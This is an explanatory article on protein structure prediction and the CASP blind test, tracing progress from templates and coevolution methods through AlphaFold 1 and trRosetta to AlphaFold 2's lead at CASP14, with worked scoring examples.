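# AlphaFold 2 at CASP14: how one laboratory leapt ahead in protein structure prediction

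## What is protein structure prediction, and how does CASP test it?

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Biologists have worked on it for about half a century. Since 1994 they have measured their progress with a blind test called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. At the fourteenth round, in November 2020, a system called AlphaFold 2 beat every other entrant by the largest margin in CASP's history. It came from DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

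### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a long molecule that a cell builds by joining amino acids end to end. There are twenty standard amino acids, and biologists call each one a residue once it is in the chain. The order of the residues is the protein's sequence. An organism's genes determine this sequence, so anyone with the DNA can read off the protein sequences cheaply and in bulk.

Most protein chains fold up in water. Some amino acids repel water and others attract it, so the chain curls up with the water-repelling ones on the inside. Many shapes would allow this, but a well-folded protein settles into one, called its native state. Soft Machines' *AI and the problems of protein folding* explains that this must be the shape with the lowest free energy. Stretches of the chain wind into helices or line up side by side as sheets, with loops between them. A protein's function in the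 cell depends on its shape, and drug designers want to know that shape because a drug molecule has to fit its target.

Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence makes sense only if the sequence determines its shape. Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed in the early 1960s that it does. They found that the unfolded chain of a purified enzyme, ribonuclease, returns to its native shape in salty water with nothing else from the cell present. According to Chen, Hassan and colleagues in *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (2022), this proved that the sequence alone holds the information needed. There are exceptions. Some large proteins get stuck without helper proteins, some switch between two folds, and around 30% of the proteins in human cells have no settled fold at all, according to Soft Machines.

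### Why laboratory structures are slow and costly

Experimenters have three main ways to measure a structure. In X-ray crystallography, they purify the protein, get it to crystallize, and infer the positions of the atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on protein in solution and suits small molecules. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) takes images of frozen molecules, needs no crystals, and suits large assemblies.

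Any of these can fail partway. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) mention a microbial receptor for which their laboratory had X-ray data but, for almost a decade, no structure. They were stuck on the phase problem. Calculating a structure requires both the strength and the phase of each scattered beam, but a detector records only the strength. Crystallographers usually get around this by borrowing phases from a similar structure that has already been solved, but the laboratory had none that was close enough.

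Estimates of the cost of determining a structure vary widely. The protein-modelling researcher couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), recalls that a structure often took years and millions of dollars before AlphaFold 2. Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, put the cost of replacing 214,070 known structures at about $21 billion, or just under $100,000 each, and note that crystallographers can now solve a smaller protein in days to weeks. Both estimates can be true, because the average includes many easy structures, while the proteins that most needed a prediction were usually hard ones.

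The Protein Data Bank (PDB), opened in 1971, is the public archive where experimenters deposit the structures they determine. Most journals will not publish a structure without a deposit. Every group that trains a structure predictor relies on this archive. It held about 2,800 structures at the first CASP and almost 175,000 at CASP14, according to *Target classification in the 14th round of the critical assessment of protein structure prediction* (Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021). It passed 250,000 in February 2026 (RCSB PDB, *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, 2026).

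### Two problems under one name

Scientists use "protein folding problem" to mean either predicting a protein's final structure from its amino acid sequence or explaining how the chain folds into that structure. The second problem includes which parts form early, what holds them together, and how a molecule with an astronomical number of possible shapes finds the right one so quickly. Pennacchietti, Di Felice and colleagues (2026) judge in *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways* that artificial intelligence has largely dealt with prediction, but that the folding mechanism remains unresolved.

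The double meaning has caused some disagreement over what AlphaFold 2 achieved. CASP's organisers described its results as a solution to the classical protein folding problem, meaning prediction for single proteins. Chen and colleagues object that a program which draws on patterns in finished structures skips the folding process, and they compare it to jumping to the last scene of a film and learning how the story ends but not why. Lupas and colleagues regard the demand that a solution should also bring understanding as a matter of semantics. CASP compares final atomic positions, so a high score is evidence of accurate prediction but shows almost nothing about how the chain folded.

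### What a predictor can work from

The oldest reliable aid to prediction is a **template**, a known structure of a related protein. Evolution changes sequences much faster than it changes shapes, because a protein that loses its shape usually stops working. As a rule of thumb, couteiral says templates become useful when roughly 25 to 30% of the amino acids are identical. Above that threshold, a modeller can use the related protein's structure as a scaffold, substitute the target protein's amino acids and adjust the loops. This works well, but only when a good template exists.

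A modeller without a template can turn to physics. If a protein's native state is its shape of lowest energy, a program could in principle calculate the energy of any arrangement of its atoms and search for the minimum. In practice, the energy formulas were crude, and the program had to search an enormous number of possible shapes with many false minima. Lupas and colleagues write that the approach had some impressive successes on small proteins but did not scale to larger ones.

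The remaining source of information is the evolutionary record. A **multiple sequence alignment (MSA)** is a table with one row for each related protein, drawn from many species, and one column for each position in the chain. Suppose that in most rows position 12 holds a positively charged amino acid and position 47 a negatively charged one, but in the rows where position 12 is negative, position 47 is positive. The two residues probably touch in the folded protein, so a mutation in one weakens the fold and a matching mutation in the other repairs it. Biologists call this **coevolution**. Enough such pairs give a rough map of which parts of the chain lie close together. By convention, two residues are in "contact" if certain carbon atoms in them are within 8 ångströms (Å), or 8 ten-billionths of a metre, of each other.

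However, two positions can vary together without touching. If residue A touches B and B touches C, a mutation in A favours a change in B, which favours a change in C. A and C then end up correlated even if they lie far apart. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C will show a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with no direct link between them. A real contact elsewhere in the protein with a correlation of 0.5 would rank below this false one.

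From about 2010, researchers got much better at separating the two cases by fitting all pairs of positions at once, a method called direct coupling analysis. It assigns each possible sequence a₁, a₂, …, a_L a probability of the form

P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) )

Here hᵢ describes how much position i favours each amino acid, and Jᵢⱼ describes how strongly positions i and j directly influence each other. The program fits h and J to best reproduce the frequencies in the alignment. In the example above, the couplings A–B and B–C account for the whole correlation between A and C, so J for that pair is near zero and the false contact is no longer listed. But the method needs many related sequences, and for proteins with few known relatives the signal was often too weak to use.

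These sources are often available for the same proteins. A protein from a well-studied family tends to have both good templates and a deep alignment, while an unusual viral protein may have neither.

### How a CASP round works

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in prediction, but their methods did much worse in real use. Lupas and colleagues explain that some of the successes may have been "postdiction" because the predictors already knew the structures they were predicting. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP in 1994 to rule this out.

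The organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved, or are about to solve, and have not made public. For CASP14, 39 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered such proteins, according to *Target highlights in CASP14*, a paper by the organisers and the laboratories. The laboratories must keep the structures private until the modelling is over. According to PDBj, the Japanese partner of the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the rules for the 2026 round forbid papers, preprints, PDB releases and conference talks before then.

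The organisers then publish the sequences and nothing else about the structure. According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, research groups typically have three weeks to submit their models and may use any mixture of software and human judgement. Automatic servers, which work without human help, have 72 hours. Independent assessors compare the models with the laboratory structures, and they see only a number for each group, which prevents favouritism. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions across all categories.

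Assessors score some proteins in parts. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact units that fold more or less independently, and a model may get each domain right but the angle between them wrong. Kinch and colleagues compared models' scores on the separate domains with their scores on the combined structure, and split a protein where the separate scores were clearly better. They also split proteins whose known relatives appear in more than one arrangement, since no one could tell from the sequence which arrangement the experimenters had captured. This produced 96 evaluation units for CASP14, which they sorted into four classes of difficulty.

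| Class | Known relatives in the PDB | Units in CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy (template-based modelling) | Close, and easy to use as templates | 27 |
| TBM-hard | Present, but harder to find or to copy from | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural similarity | 15 |
| FM (free modelling) | None detectable | 23 |

The boundaries between the categories are less sharp than they appear in the table. Kinch and colleagues considered both each unit's similarity to known structures and how well the twenty best servers had predicted it. Three small proteins, each little more than a pair of helices, had no relative recognisable by sequence, but were placed in TBM-hard because their shapes were simple and the servers predicted them reasonably well. The mix of targets also changes between rounds. Nearly half of the CASP13 units had a template from the same close family, compared with a quarter in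 CASP14, so by that measure the CASP14 targets were harder. In CASP14, 44% of the units came from viruses, whose proteins evolve quickly.

### Reading the scores

CASP's main measure is **GDT_TS**, the global distance test total score. A program lays the model over the laboratory structure and checks one atom in each residue, the alpha carbon, which belongs to the backbone of the chain. It finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions, and takes the average of the four:

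GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a protein has 100 residues, with 50 within 1 Å, 70 within 2 Å, 85 within 4 Å and 95 within 8 Å, the score is (50 + 70 + 85 + 95) / 4 = 75. The counts are cumulative, so a residue within 1 Å counts at all four cutoffs, while one that is 6 Å off counts only at the last. The five residues beyond 8 Å add nothing, however far off they are.

The main difference between GDT_TS and **RMSD** (root-mean-square deviation), the older measure that most structural biologists know, is that RMSD depends on how far off the badly placed residues are. It is calculated by squaring the distance between each predicted atom and its measured position, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Lower is better, and because of the squaring, a few large errors can dominate the result. Suppose a model has 95 residues placed to within 0.9 Å and a loose tail of five residues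 that are 20 Å off. Its RMSD is about 4.6 Å and its GDT_TS is 95. A second model, with every residue 4.6 Å out of place, has the same RMSD but a GDT_TS of 25. The first model would be very useful to a biologist and the second close to worthless, which is why CASP prefers GDT_TS for models of middling or poor quality.

Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to GDT_TS scores. A score around 20 means a largely random model. Around 50, the overall path of the chain is right. Around 70, the local arrangement is right too, and above 80, the finer details are increasingly correct. For good models, GDT_TS also converts fairly well to RMSD. Kryshtafovych and colleagues match a score of 80 to about 2.5 Å and 90 to about 1.5 Å.

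The score at which a prediction becomes as good as an experiment is less certain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues set it at about 90 and Lupas and colleagues at 95, and AlphaFold 2's median at CASP14, 92.4, falls between the two. Nobody expects 100, because laboratory structures contain errors and can differ from the protein's shape in the cell. In a crystal, for instance, neighbouring molecules press on one another and can bend a loop out of place. One CASP14 assessor, Daniel Rigden, examined 105 residues in regions where the best models disagreed with the experiment and found that 64 were close to contacts between neighbouring molecules. The hardest targets also tended to have the poorest laboratory data. Most free-modelling structures came from low-resolution X-ray work, cryo-EM or NMR, whereas 90% of those in the easiest class came from higher-resolution X-ray data. Some of the drop in scores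 from easy to hard targets may therefore reflect errors in the measured structures rather than in the predictions.

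## How fast was the field improving before 2020?

At the first CASP in 1994, predictions for proteins with no known relative were close to random. By CASP13 in 2018, the best predictions usually had the overall fold right. Most of that improvement came in two bursts, one in the late 1990s and the other after 2012. Scores hardly changed in the ten or so years between them.

### The record from CASP1 to CASP13

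In 1994 modellers could rely only on templates, and they struggled to build models closer to the target than the template was. Lupas and colleagues blame errors in choosing the template and aligning its sequence with the target's, and add that attempts to improve a model with physics seemed to make it worse. In 1996 one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed", as results had improved a little.

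The gains from CASP3 to CASP5 (1998 to 2002) came mainly from finding more distant relatives of the target proteins. A simple search compares one sequence with another and misses relatives that have drifted too far apart. PSI-BLAST, a search program from 1997, finds more of them by searching repeatedly. Pearce and Zhang (2021) explain in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* that the program collects the close relatives, works out which amino acids tend to occur at each position, and searches again with that profile instead of the original sequence. Each pass can bring in more distant relatives, which then update the profile. This gave many targets of moderate difficulty a usable template, but it didn't help when the PDB contained no relative.

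After CASP5, overall progress nearly stopped, though there were some useful advances. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that at CASP7 some models were more accurate than anything a modeller could get from the single best template, and that automatic servers were catching up with human teams. One of those servers, I-TASSER, from Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan, cut pieces out of several templates and reassembled them, but like the other methods, it still needed templates.

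Pearce and Zhang's figures show where the later improvement came from. They use the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model's overall shape matches the real structure. A score above 0.5 means the two share the same fold. For each target, Pearce and Zhang took the best first-choice model from any group, then averaged the scores across targets.

| Round | Targets with templates | Free-modelling targets |
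|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| CASP11 (2014) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| CASP12 (2016) | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Scores on targets with templates barely changed in twelve years. Scores on free-modelling targets rose by 0.09 over the first eight years, by the same amount in the next two, and by the same amount again in the last two. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in the average difficulty of free-modelling targets over the last three CASP rounds of this period, so easier targets do not explain the rise.

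### Separating direct from indirect correlations

The rise began with direct coupling analysis and related methods, which filter out indirect correlations. PSICOV, a program from 2012, does this by inverting a matrix. Take the earlier example of residues A, B and C, where A and C have a correlation of 0.64 only because each has a correlation of 0.8 with B. With rows separated by semicolons, the correlation matrix and its inverse are

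C = [1, 0.8, 0.64; 0.8, 1, 0.8; 0.64, 0.8, 1]

C⁻¹ ≈ [2.8, −2.2, 0; −2.2, 4.6, −2.2; 0, −2.2, 2.8]

In the inverse, the entry for A and C is zero, while the entries for the two real contacts are nonzero. Real alignments are messier because each position can hold any of twenty amino acids and a limited number of sequences makes every correlation uncertain.

In *AlphaFold at CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2019) traces the basic coevolution method to the late 1990s, when researchers could test it only in simulation because they did not have enough sequences from real protein families. Cheap DNA sequencing later supplied those sequences, but coevolution made little difference at CASP11 because most of the free-modelling targets still had too few known relatives.

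CASP measures contact prediction by precision, the share of a group's most confident predictions that are right. It takes one prediction for every five residues in the protein, or 30 for a protein of 150 residues. Only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain count, since residues close together in the sequence are bound to be near each other. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best groups had stayed at a precision of 20% or a little more for many years, or about 6 correct out of 30. At CASP12 the best group reached 47%, or 14 out of 30.

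Most leading groups turned contacts into a structure by adding them to programs they already had. Rosetta, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, builds a model out of short fragments of known structures. It swaps fragments at random and tends to keep the swaps that lower an energy score. Given a list of predicted contacts, it can also favor models that bring those pairs of amino acids together, which greatly narrows the search.

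### From contacts to distances

Early neural networks for contact prediction used only a small window of residues around each pair. In 2017 Jinbo Xu's group introduced RaptorX-Contact, which treats the whole contact map as an image. A protein of L residues gives a grid of L × L pixels, one for each pair, and the network labels every pixel as contact or non-contact. It starts from the coevolution data described above and learns from known structures what real contact maps look like. For example, two strands lying side by side produce a line of contacts, so the network can fill in a gap in such a line and discount an isolated dot. Xu's group could train a network of about 60 layers because it was a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input.

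Deep learning probably explains little of the rise at CASP12. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the statistical treatment of indirect correlations, and AlQuraishi notes that the best group in structure prediction made little use of deep networks. The networks had their full effect at CASP13, where the best contact precision rose to 70% and several groups came close. The networks also needed fewer related sequences. On 10 of the 31 free-modelling targets, the best set of top contact predictions contained no errors.

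By then Xu had moved on to predicting distances. A contact map treats a pair 9 Å apart and a pair 40 Å apart as the same, since neither is in contact. Xu's new network instead gave a probability for each distance range, such as 10% for 4 to 4.5 Å. His method used the mean and spread of the predicted distances to calculate an upper and a lower limit for each pair. A standard program, CNS, then searched for a structure that fitted these limits.

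### How AlphaFold 1 worked

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold 1. Like Xu's method, it predicted distances from an alignment with a deep residual network, but it used the predictions differently. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the system in detail.

The network takes as input the protein's sequence and features calculated from its alignment, including the raw coupling values for every pair of positions. It has 220 residual blocks and, according to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, 21 million parameters. DeepMind trained it on about 29,000 protein domains from the PDB. For each pair of residues, the network gives a probability for each of 64 equal distance bins between 2 and 22 Å. A narrower peak in these probabilities means a more certain prediction.

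The next step turns these probabilities into an energy function for that one protein. The program draws a smooth curve through the bins for each pair and adds up

V = −Σ ln [ P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) / P_ref(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

over all pairs of residues i and j, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them in the model. P is the network's prediction. P_ref comes from a second, smaller network that knows the protein's length but not its sequence, so it describes how far apart such residues usually are in any protein. Suppose P is 0.20 at 6 Å and P_ref is 0.02. Placing the pair 6 Å apart then contributes −ln 10, or −2.3, to the energy. If at 15 Å P is 0.005 and P_ref is still 0.02, the contribution is +1.4. The model therefore has a lower energy when the pair is at the distance the network favours. Two further terms favour likely angles along the backbone and keep atoms from overlapping.

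Finally, the program searches for the shape with the lowest energy. It describes the backbone by two angles per residue, so for a protein of 150 residues it adjusts 300 angles, guided by 11,175 pairwise distances. Because the energy changes smoothly with every angle, the program can calculate which way to turn each one to reduce the energy, turn them all slightly, and repeat. This method, called gradient descent, usually settles after a few hundred steps, though possibly on a shape that has the lowest energy only among similar shapes. At CASP13 DeepMind therefore ran it 5,000 times per protein, often restarting from an earlier good result with some random changes, and chose the lowest-energy structure as its first submission.

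Gradient descent had rarely been enough to find a protein's structure before, because ordinary energy functions have many false minima. Good distance predictions for thousands of residue pairs smooth out most of these minima. DeepMind's team did not expect this at first and began CASP13 with fragment assembly, the approach Rosetta uses. It added gradient descent about halfway through the round.

The accuracy of the distances mattered most. When Senior and colleagues removed the distance term, the average TM-score on their test proteins fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. Removing the reference correction (P_ref), the angle term or the overlap term made only a slight difference, although AlQuraishi had guessed after the conference that P_ref was important.

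At CASP13, 43 domains had no template or only a remote one. AlphaFold 1 predicted 24 of them with a TM-score of at least 0.7, while the next best group predicted 14. Its lead was smaller across all targets, and it had the best model for only about a third of them. Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational". Abriata, Tamò and Dal Peraro (2019), who assessed the hard targets, likewise saw a sizable improvement that built on the progress from CASP11 to CASP12.

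### Was it worth 1.8 normal rounds?

A few days after the CASP13 conference, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had entered a method of his own, estimated the size of the advance in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He calculated how much the leading group's average GDT_TS on free-modelling targets had risen per round, on average, from CASP10 to CASP12. AlphaFold 1's gain over the CASP12 leader was about 1.8 times that. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) puts the rise in AlQuraishi's plot at 40 to about 58 points, which would make the average gain about 10 points per round. Zhang's group, in second place, had made almost exactly the average gain. By this reckoning, the field would have made a little over half of the advance without DeepMind, which contributed the other 0.8 of an average round's gain.

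AlQuraishi advises taking the figure "with a mountainful of salt". His baseline for a normal round comes from only two intervals, and target difficulty can vary between rounds, though the organisers' later check suggests this was a minor problem. GDT_TS also depends more on getting the overall fold right than on fine detail. Scores on GDT_HA, which halves all four distance cutoffs, still showed a good trend but were much further from a solution. Neither measure shows whether a small region that matters to a drug designer is correct.

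The short baseline is the most serious of these weaknesses. AlQuraishi also writes that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large in points as AlphaFold 1's. If both gains were about 18 points and the average over the two rounds before AlphaFold 1 was 10, the gain from CASP10 to CASP11 would have been only about 2. AlphaFold 1's gain was therefore equal to roughly one round of progress at CASP12's rate, 1.8 rounds at the average rate of the two rounds before it, and many more at the rate of the flat years. Pearce and Zhang's TM-scores rose by 0.09 in both 2016 and 2018, which also suggests that a fast pace continued rather than suddenly accelerated. These figures make it hard to accept couteiral's recollection that AlphaFold 1 moved template-free prediction further in one round than the field had managed in a decade.

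AlQuraishi expected average scores to reach about 85 within two more rounds, or four years, if progress continued at AlphaFold 1's pace, but he saw no real reason to count on this without new ideas.

AlQuraishi also argued that academic groups had already had most of what they needed. Xu's group had good distance predictions but a simple folding program, while Zhang's group had one of the best folding programs but gave it only predicted contacts. Each group kept its work to itself until the results came out, so nobody combined the two approaches. AlQuraishi thought that a combined system might have rivalled AlphaFold 1, though he called this highly speculative. He put the likely gain at "half CASP", which, added to the one normal round of progress Zhang's group had made, would have given about 1.5 rounds, compared with 1.8 for AlphaFold 1.

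### trRosetta and the academic response

AlQuraishi thought that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas that others could copy, and predicted that academic groups would soon benefit. The main test of this prediction was trRosetta, a joint project of Jianyi Yang at Nankai University and Baker's laboratory. The team posted its preprint in November 2019, just under a year after CASP13 and two months before DeepMind's full paper came out in *Nature*.

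Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations*, followed AlphaFold 1 in turning predicted distributions into an energy and minimising it. Their main addition was to predict five angles describing how two residues are turned relative to each other, as well as the distance between them. Together these six numbers fix the relative position of the two pieces of backbone. Distances alone cannot do this, because a structure and its mirror image have the same distances.

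On the 31 free-modelling targets from CASP13, trRosetta had an average TM-score of 0.625, compared with 0.587 for AlphaFold 1 and 0.491 for Zhang's server. Du (2021) adds that training trRosetta took less computing power. The comparison was somewhat unfair to AlphaFold 1, because DeepMind had made its predictions blind and the trRosetta team had not. The trRosetta team also had access to more sequences, and warned that it might be overestimating its lead. These results suggest that academics had roughly caught up with AlphaFold 1 within a year, but don't establish that they had overtaken it.

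The same experiments partly test AlQuraishi's idea of combining Xu's and Zhang's methods. When Yang and colleagues took distance predictions from Xu's public server and folded them with their own program instead of CNS, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.45, still below Zhang's server. With a basic version of their own network, which predicted only distances and found contacts about as well as the leading CASP13 methods, they scored 0.537, almost exactly halfway between Zhang's server and AlphaFold 1. Neither test used Zhang's folding program, so the results are not conclusive, but they fit "half CASP" better than the claim that the combined system would have rivalled AlphaFold 1.

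Yang and colleagues released their code, and other groups quickly adopted the approach. By CASP14 in 2020, many top groups, including Zhang's, predicted both distances and orientations. Baker's group, using trRosetta, came second to AlphaFold 2 among the human teams, according to Yang Lab's *trRosetta News*. Excluding DeepMind's entry, the best free-modelling predictions at CASP14 averaged a TM-score of 0.69, up from 0.65 two years earlier, even though more targets had few known relatives.

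## How far ahead of the other groups was AlphaFold 2 at CASP14?

AlphaFold 2 had the most accurate model for all but about four of the 92 protein domains it attempted, and on many of the hard ones no other group's model was nearly as accurate. At CASP14, 97 research groups entered 215 methods, and assessors scored 96 evaluation units. The organisers had reserved four easier targets for automatic servers. DeepMind entered as a human team, which probably explains why it predicted only 92 of the 96 units.

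*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2. Counting the best of the five models that a group may submit for each target, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 domains and above 70 on 87. DeepMind's announcement gave a median of 87.0 for free-modelling targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at the best model from any group for each target, which was nearly always AlphaFold 2's. The best model scored above 90 for about 30% of free-modelling targets and at least 80 for three quarters of them. In the easiest class, it scored at least 90 for every target.

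### The official ranking

CASP ranks groups by Z-scores. A Z-score is the distance between one model's score and the average score for that target, counted in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's GDT_TS, μ is the average over all groups' models for the target, and σ is their standard deviation. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, the official table of 146 entries, CASP takes each group's first-choice model, removes models with a Z-score below −2, and recalculates the average and standard deviation from the rest. Any model still below −2 gets exactly −2, which limits how much one very poor model can lower the total of a group that tried something new. CASP then adds up each group's Z-scores over all targets.

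AlphaFold 2 scored a total of 244.0, an average of 2.65 per domain. David Baker's group came second with 90.8, an average of 0.99. A second entry from Baker's laboratory scored 89.0, and the best entry from any other laboratory scored 72.5.

The ratio of the total Z-scores, 244.0 to 90.8, is about 2.7, but that doesn't mean AlphaFold 2 was 2.7 times as accurate. Suppose the average model for a target has a GDT_TS of 50, with a standard deviation of 15. A model that scores 90 then has a Z-score of (90 − 50) / 15 = 2.67, and one that scores 65 has a Z-score of 1. The ratio of the Z-scores is 2.67, although the better model's GDT_TS is only 1.4 times the other's. If some of the weakest groups had not taken part, and the average were 60 with the same standard deviation, the same two models would have Z-scores of 2 and 0.33, a ratio of 6. The totals are good evidence that AlphaFold 2 stood out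 on target after target, but GDT_TS and RMSD are better measures of the size of the gap.

### The gap in accuracy

*Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) assessed the 38 units in the two hardest classes. AlphaFold 2's first-choice models averaged a GDT_TS of 84.6, compared with 66.5 for the best first-choice model from any other group on each unit. No single rival produced all of those best models, so the 18-point gap understates AlphaFold 2's lead over any one group. In practice, models at the lower score have the right overall fold, while models at the higher score also have most of the details right.

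The review *Protein Structure Prediction* gives average TM-scores on 87 targets for AlphaFold 2 and five other entries. Among the other five, Baker's group had the highest overall average.

| Class | AlphaFold 2 | Baker's group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| TBM-hard | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| FM/TBM | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| FM | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

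AlphaFold 2's lead was twice as large in the hardest class as in the easiest. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020), who assessed high-accuracy modelling, used a different scoring formula and reported the same pattern at the CASP14 conference.

The gap varied widely from target to target. Among the proteins in *Target highlights in CASP14*, the best and second-best models of T1068, a DNA-binding domain, scored 96.1 and 61.0, while those of T1083, a simple pair of helices, tied at 87.8. One of the widest gaps was on T1064, the SARS-CoV-2 protein ORF8, where AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 and the runner-up 42.9. But on about 40% of the difficult units, Kinch and colleagues found at least one other group within 15% of AlphaFold 2's score.

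The gap looks larger in ångströms. DeepMind's *Nature* paper, reprinted in HackerNoon's *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*, gives AlphaFold 2 an error of 1.5 Å over all atoms, compared with 3.5 Å for the best alternative method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, so a loose tail does not dominate them. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) reports that, for alpha carbons alone, a quarter of the predictions were within 1 Å, half within 1.6 Å and three quarters within 2.5 Å. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog post *CASP14*, by a student who attended the conference, reports larger errors, with a mean RMSD of 3.8 Å and only 36% of targets under 2 Å. These figures must come from a different measurement, possibly of whole proteins, where one badly placed domain inflates the RMSD.

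Much of AlphaFold 2's advantage was in the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do most of a protein's chemistry. GDT_TS does not measure them, so Kinch and colleagues used a similar score that does on seven difficult targets with high-quality experimental data. AlphaFold 2 averaged 62.6, and the next best groups averaged 29.8. They caution that a side chain cannot be in the right place if its backbone is in the wrong place, so part of this gap is due to AlphaFold 2's more accurate backbones.

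### On how many targets did it come first?

Sources differ on how many targets AlphaFold 2 predicted best. AlQuraishi counts 88 of 97, and Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) count 89 in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*. By these counts, AlphaFold 2 was not best on eight or nine targets, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that another group got a higher GDT_TS on only four.

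The likely explanation is that DeepMind did not attempt every target. Its 88 wins and four losses add up to 92, the number of domains it entered. The remaining targets in the list of 97 would then be mostly the ones reserved for servers. One tie, such as T1083, or a different scoring formula could account for the difference between 88 and 89. Kinch and colleagues found two losses, but they counted only the 38 difficult units. On this reading, AlphaFold 2 won about 96% of the domains it entered, whereas AlphaFold 1 had won about a third.

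### The rest of the field had also improved

The other groups had also improved since 2018. Pereira and colleagues found that the second-best method, an updated version of trRosetta from Baker's group, was more accurate than AlphaFold 1 had been at CASP13. AlphaFold 1 did not take part in CASP14, so they had to compare results on different proteins and allow for how difficult each was. The other groups' gains were in predicting the backbone. Excluding AlphaFold 2, the best side-chain predictions at CASP14 were no better than those of 2016.

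On difficult targets, the best first-choice models from groups other than DeepMind averaged 66.5, up from 62 for the best of all groups at CASP13. The best models from automatic servers averaged 61 on these targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge that servers at CASP14 roughly matched the best results from any human or server group two years earlier. Some of these servers were open to the public, so biologists in 2020 could get free predictions about as good as the best available in 2018.

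Several of the human teams relied on these servers. One high-ranking entry, FEIG-R2, started from models by Yang Zhang's server and refined them with physics simulations. Where the server had the fold right, this improved 21 of 23 models, by 5 points on average. For the membrane protein T1100, Lupas and colleagues found that 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups had submitted the output of tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, in some cases with small changes. AlphaFold 2 therefore beat fewer independent attempts than the number of groups at CASP14 suggests.

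### Was it an easy year?

Easy targets could not explain AlphaFold 2's lead, because they would have raised every group's scores. The evidence also suggests that they did not inflate its median of 92.4. According to the assessors' comparison in the Oxford post, the free-modelling targets had fewer close relatives in the PDB than the CASP13 targets and the poorest templates of the last four rounds. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* also points out that CASP targets are harder on average than a new PDB structure picked at random.

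There is some doubt about how much harder the CASP14 targets were than those of earlier years. In their paper on target classification, Kinch and colleagues say they kept some multidomain proteins whole that earlier assessors would have split, which made the set look harder. They also judged difficulty from public sequence databases, while many predictors searched larger collections of DNA from soil and seawater. Kinch and colleagues later found that these collections added few related sequences for the proteins that had almost none.

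Splitting proteins into domains may also have understated AlphaFold 2's lead. The assessors split T1053, a bacterial protein of 576 residues, into two domains because most groups could not position them correctly relative to each other. AlphaFold 2 scored 89.4 on the two domains together.

### Could it have known the answers?

The target structures were not public, so AlphaFold 2 could not have seen them in the PDB data it learned from. It could have reproduced structures it already knew only if someone had leaked the targets or if it copied close relatives of them.

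The assessors considered the possibility of cheating. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, Nick Grishin remarked that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues then offered, as target T1100, a receptor whose structure their laboratory had failed to solve from X-ray data for almost a decade. Nobody had the structure, so it could not have been leaked. AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, and the laboratory used it to supply the missing phases and solve the structure. The next best models scored about 55 and had too many local errors to work well for this purpose.

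Pereira and colleagues ran a similar test more widely, using AlphaFold 2's models to interpret the original X-ray data for 32 targets. They succeeded with 30, and in 26 cases they did not need to trim the model. They did not run the test on the other groups' models, which would have taken a lot of computing, so the results are evidence of AlphaFold 2's accuracy but not of its lead.

AlphaFold 2 produced some of its best models with almost nothing to copy from related proteins. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* singles out T1078, whose closest known relative shared only 9.8% of its sequence. AlphaFold 2's model of it was the most useful of any for interpreting X-ray data. For T1037, a 404-residue piece of a virus enzyme, the most similar known structure scored 15.3 out of 100 for similarity to the target, while AlphaFold 2's model scored 92.7.

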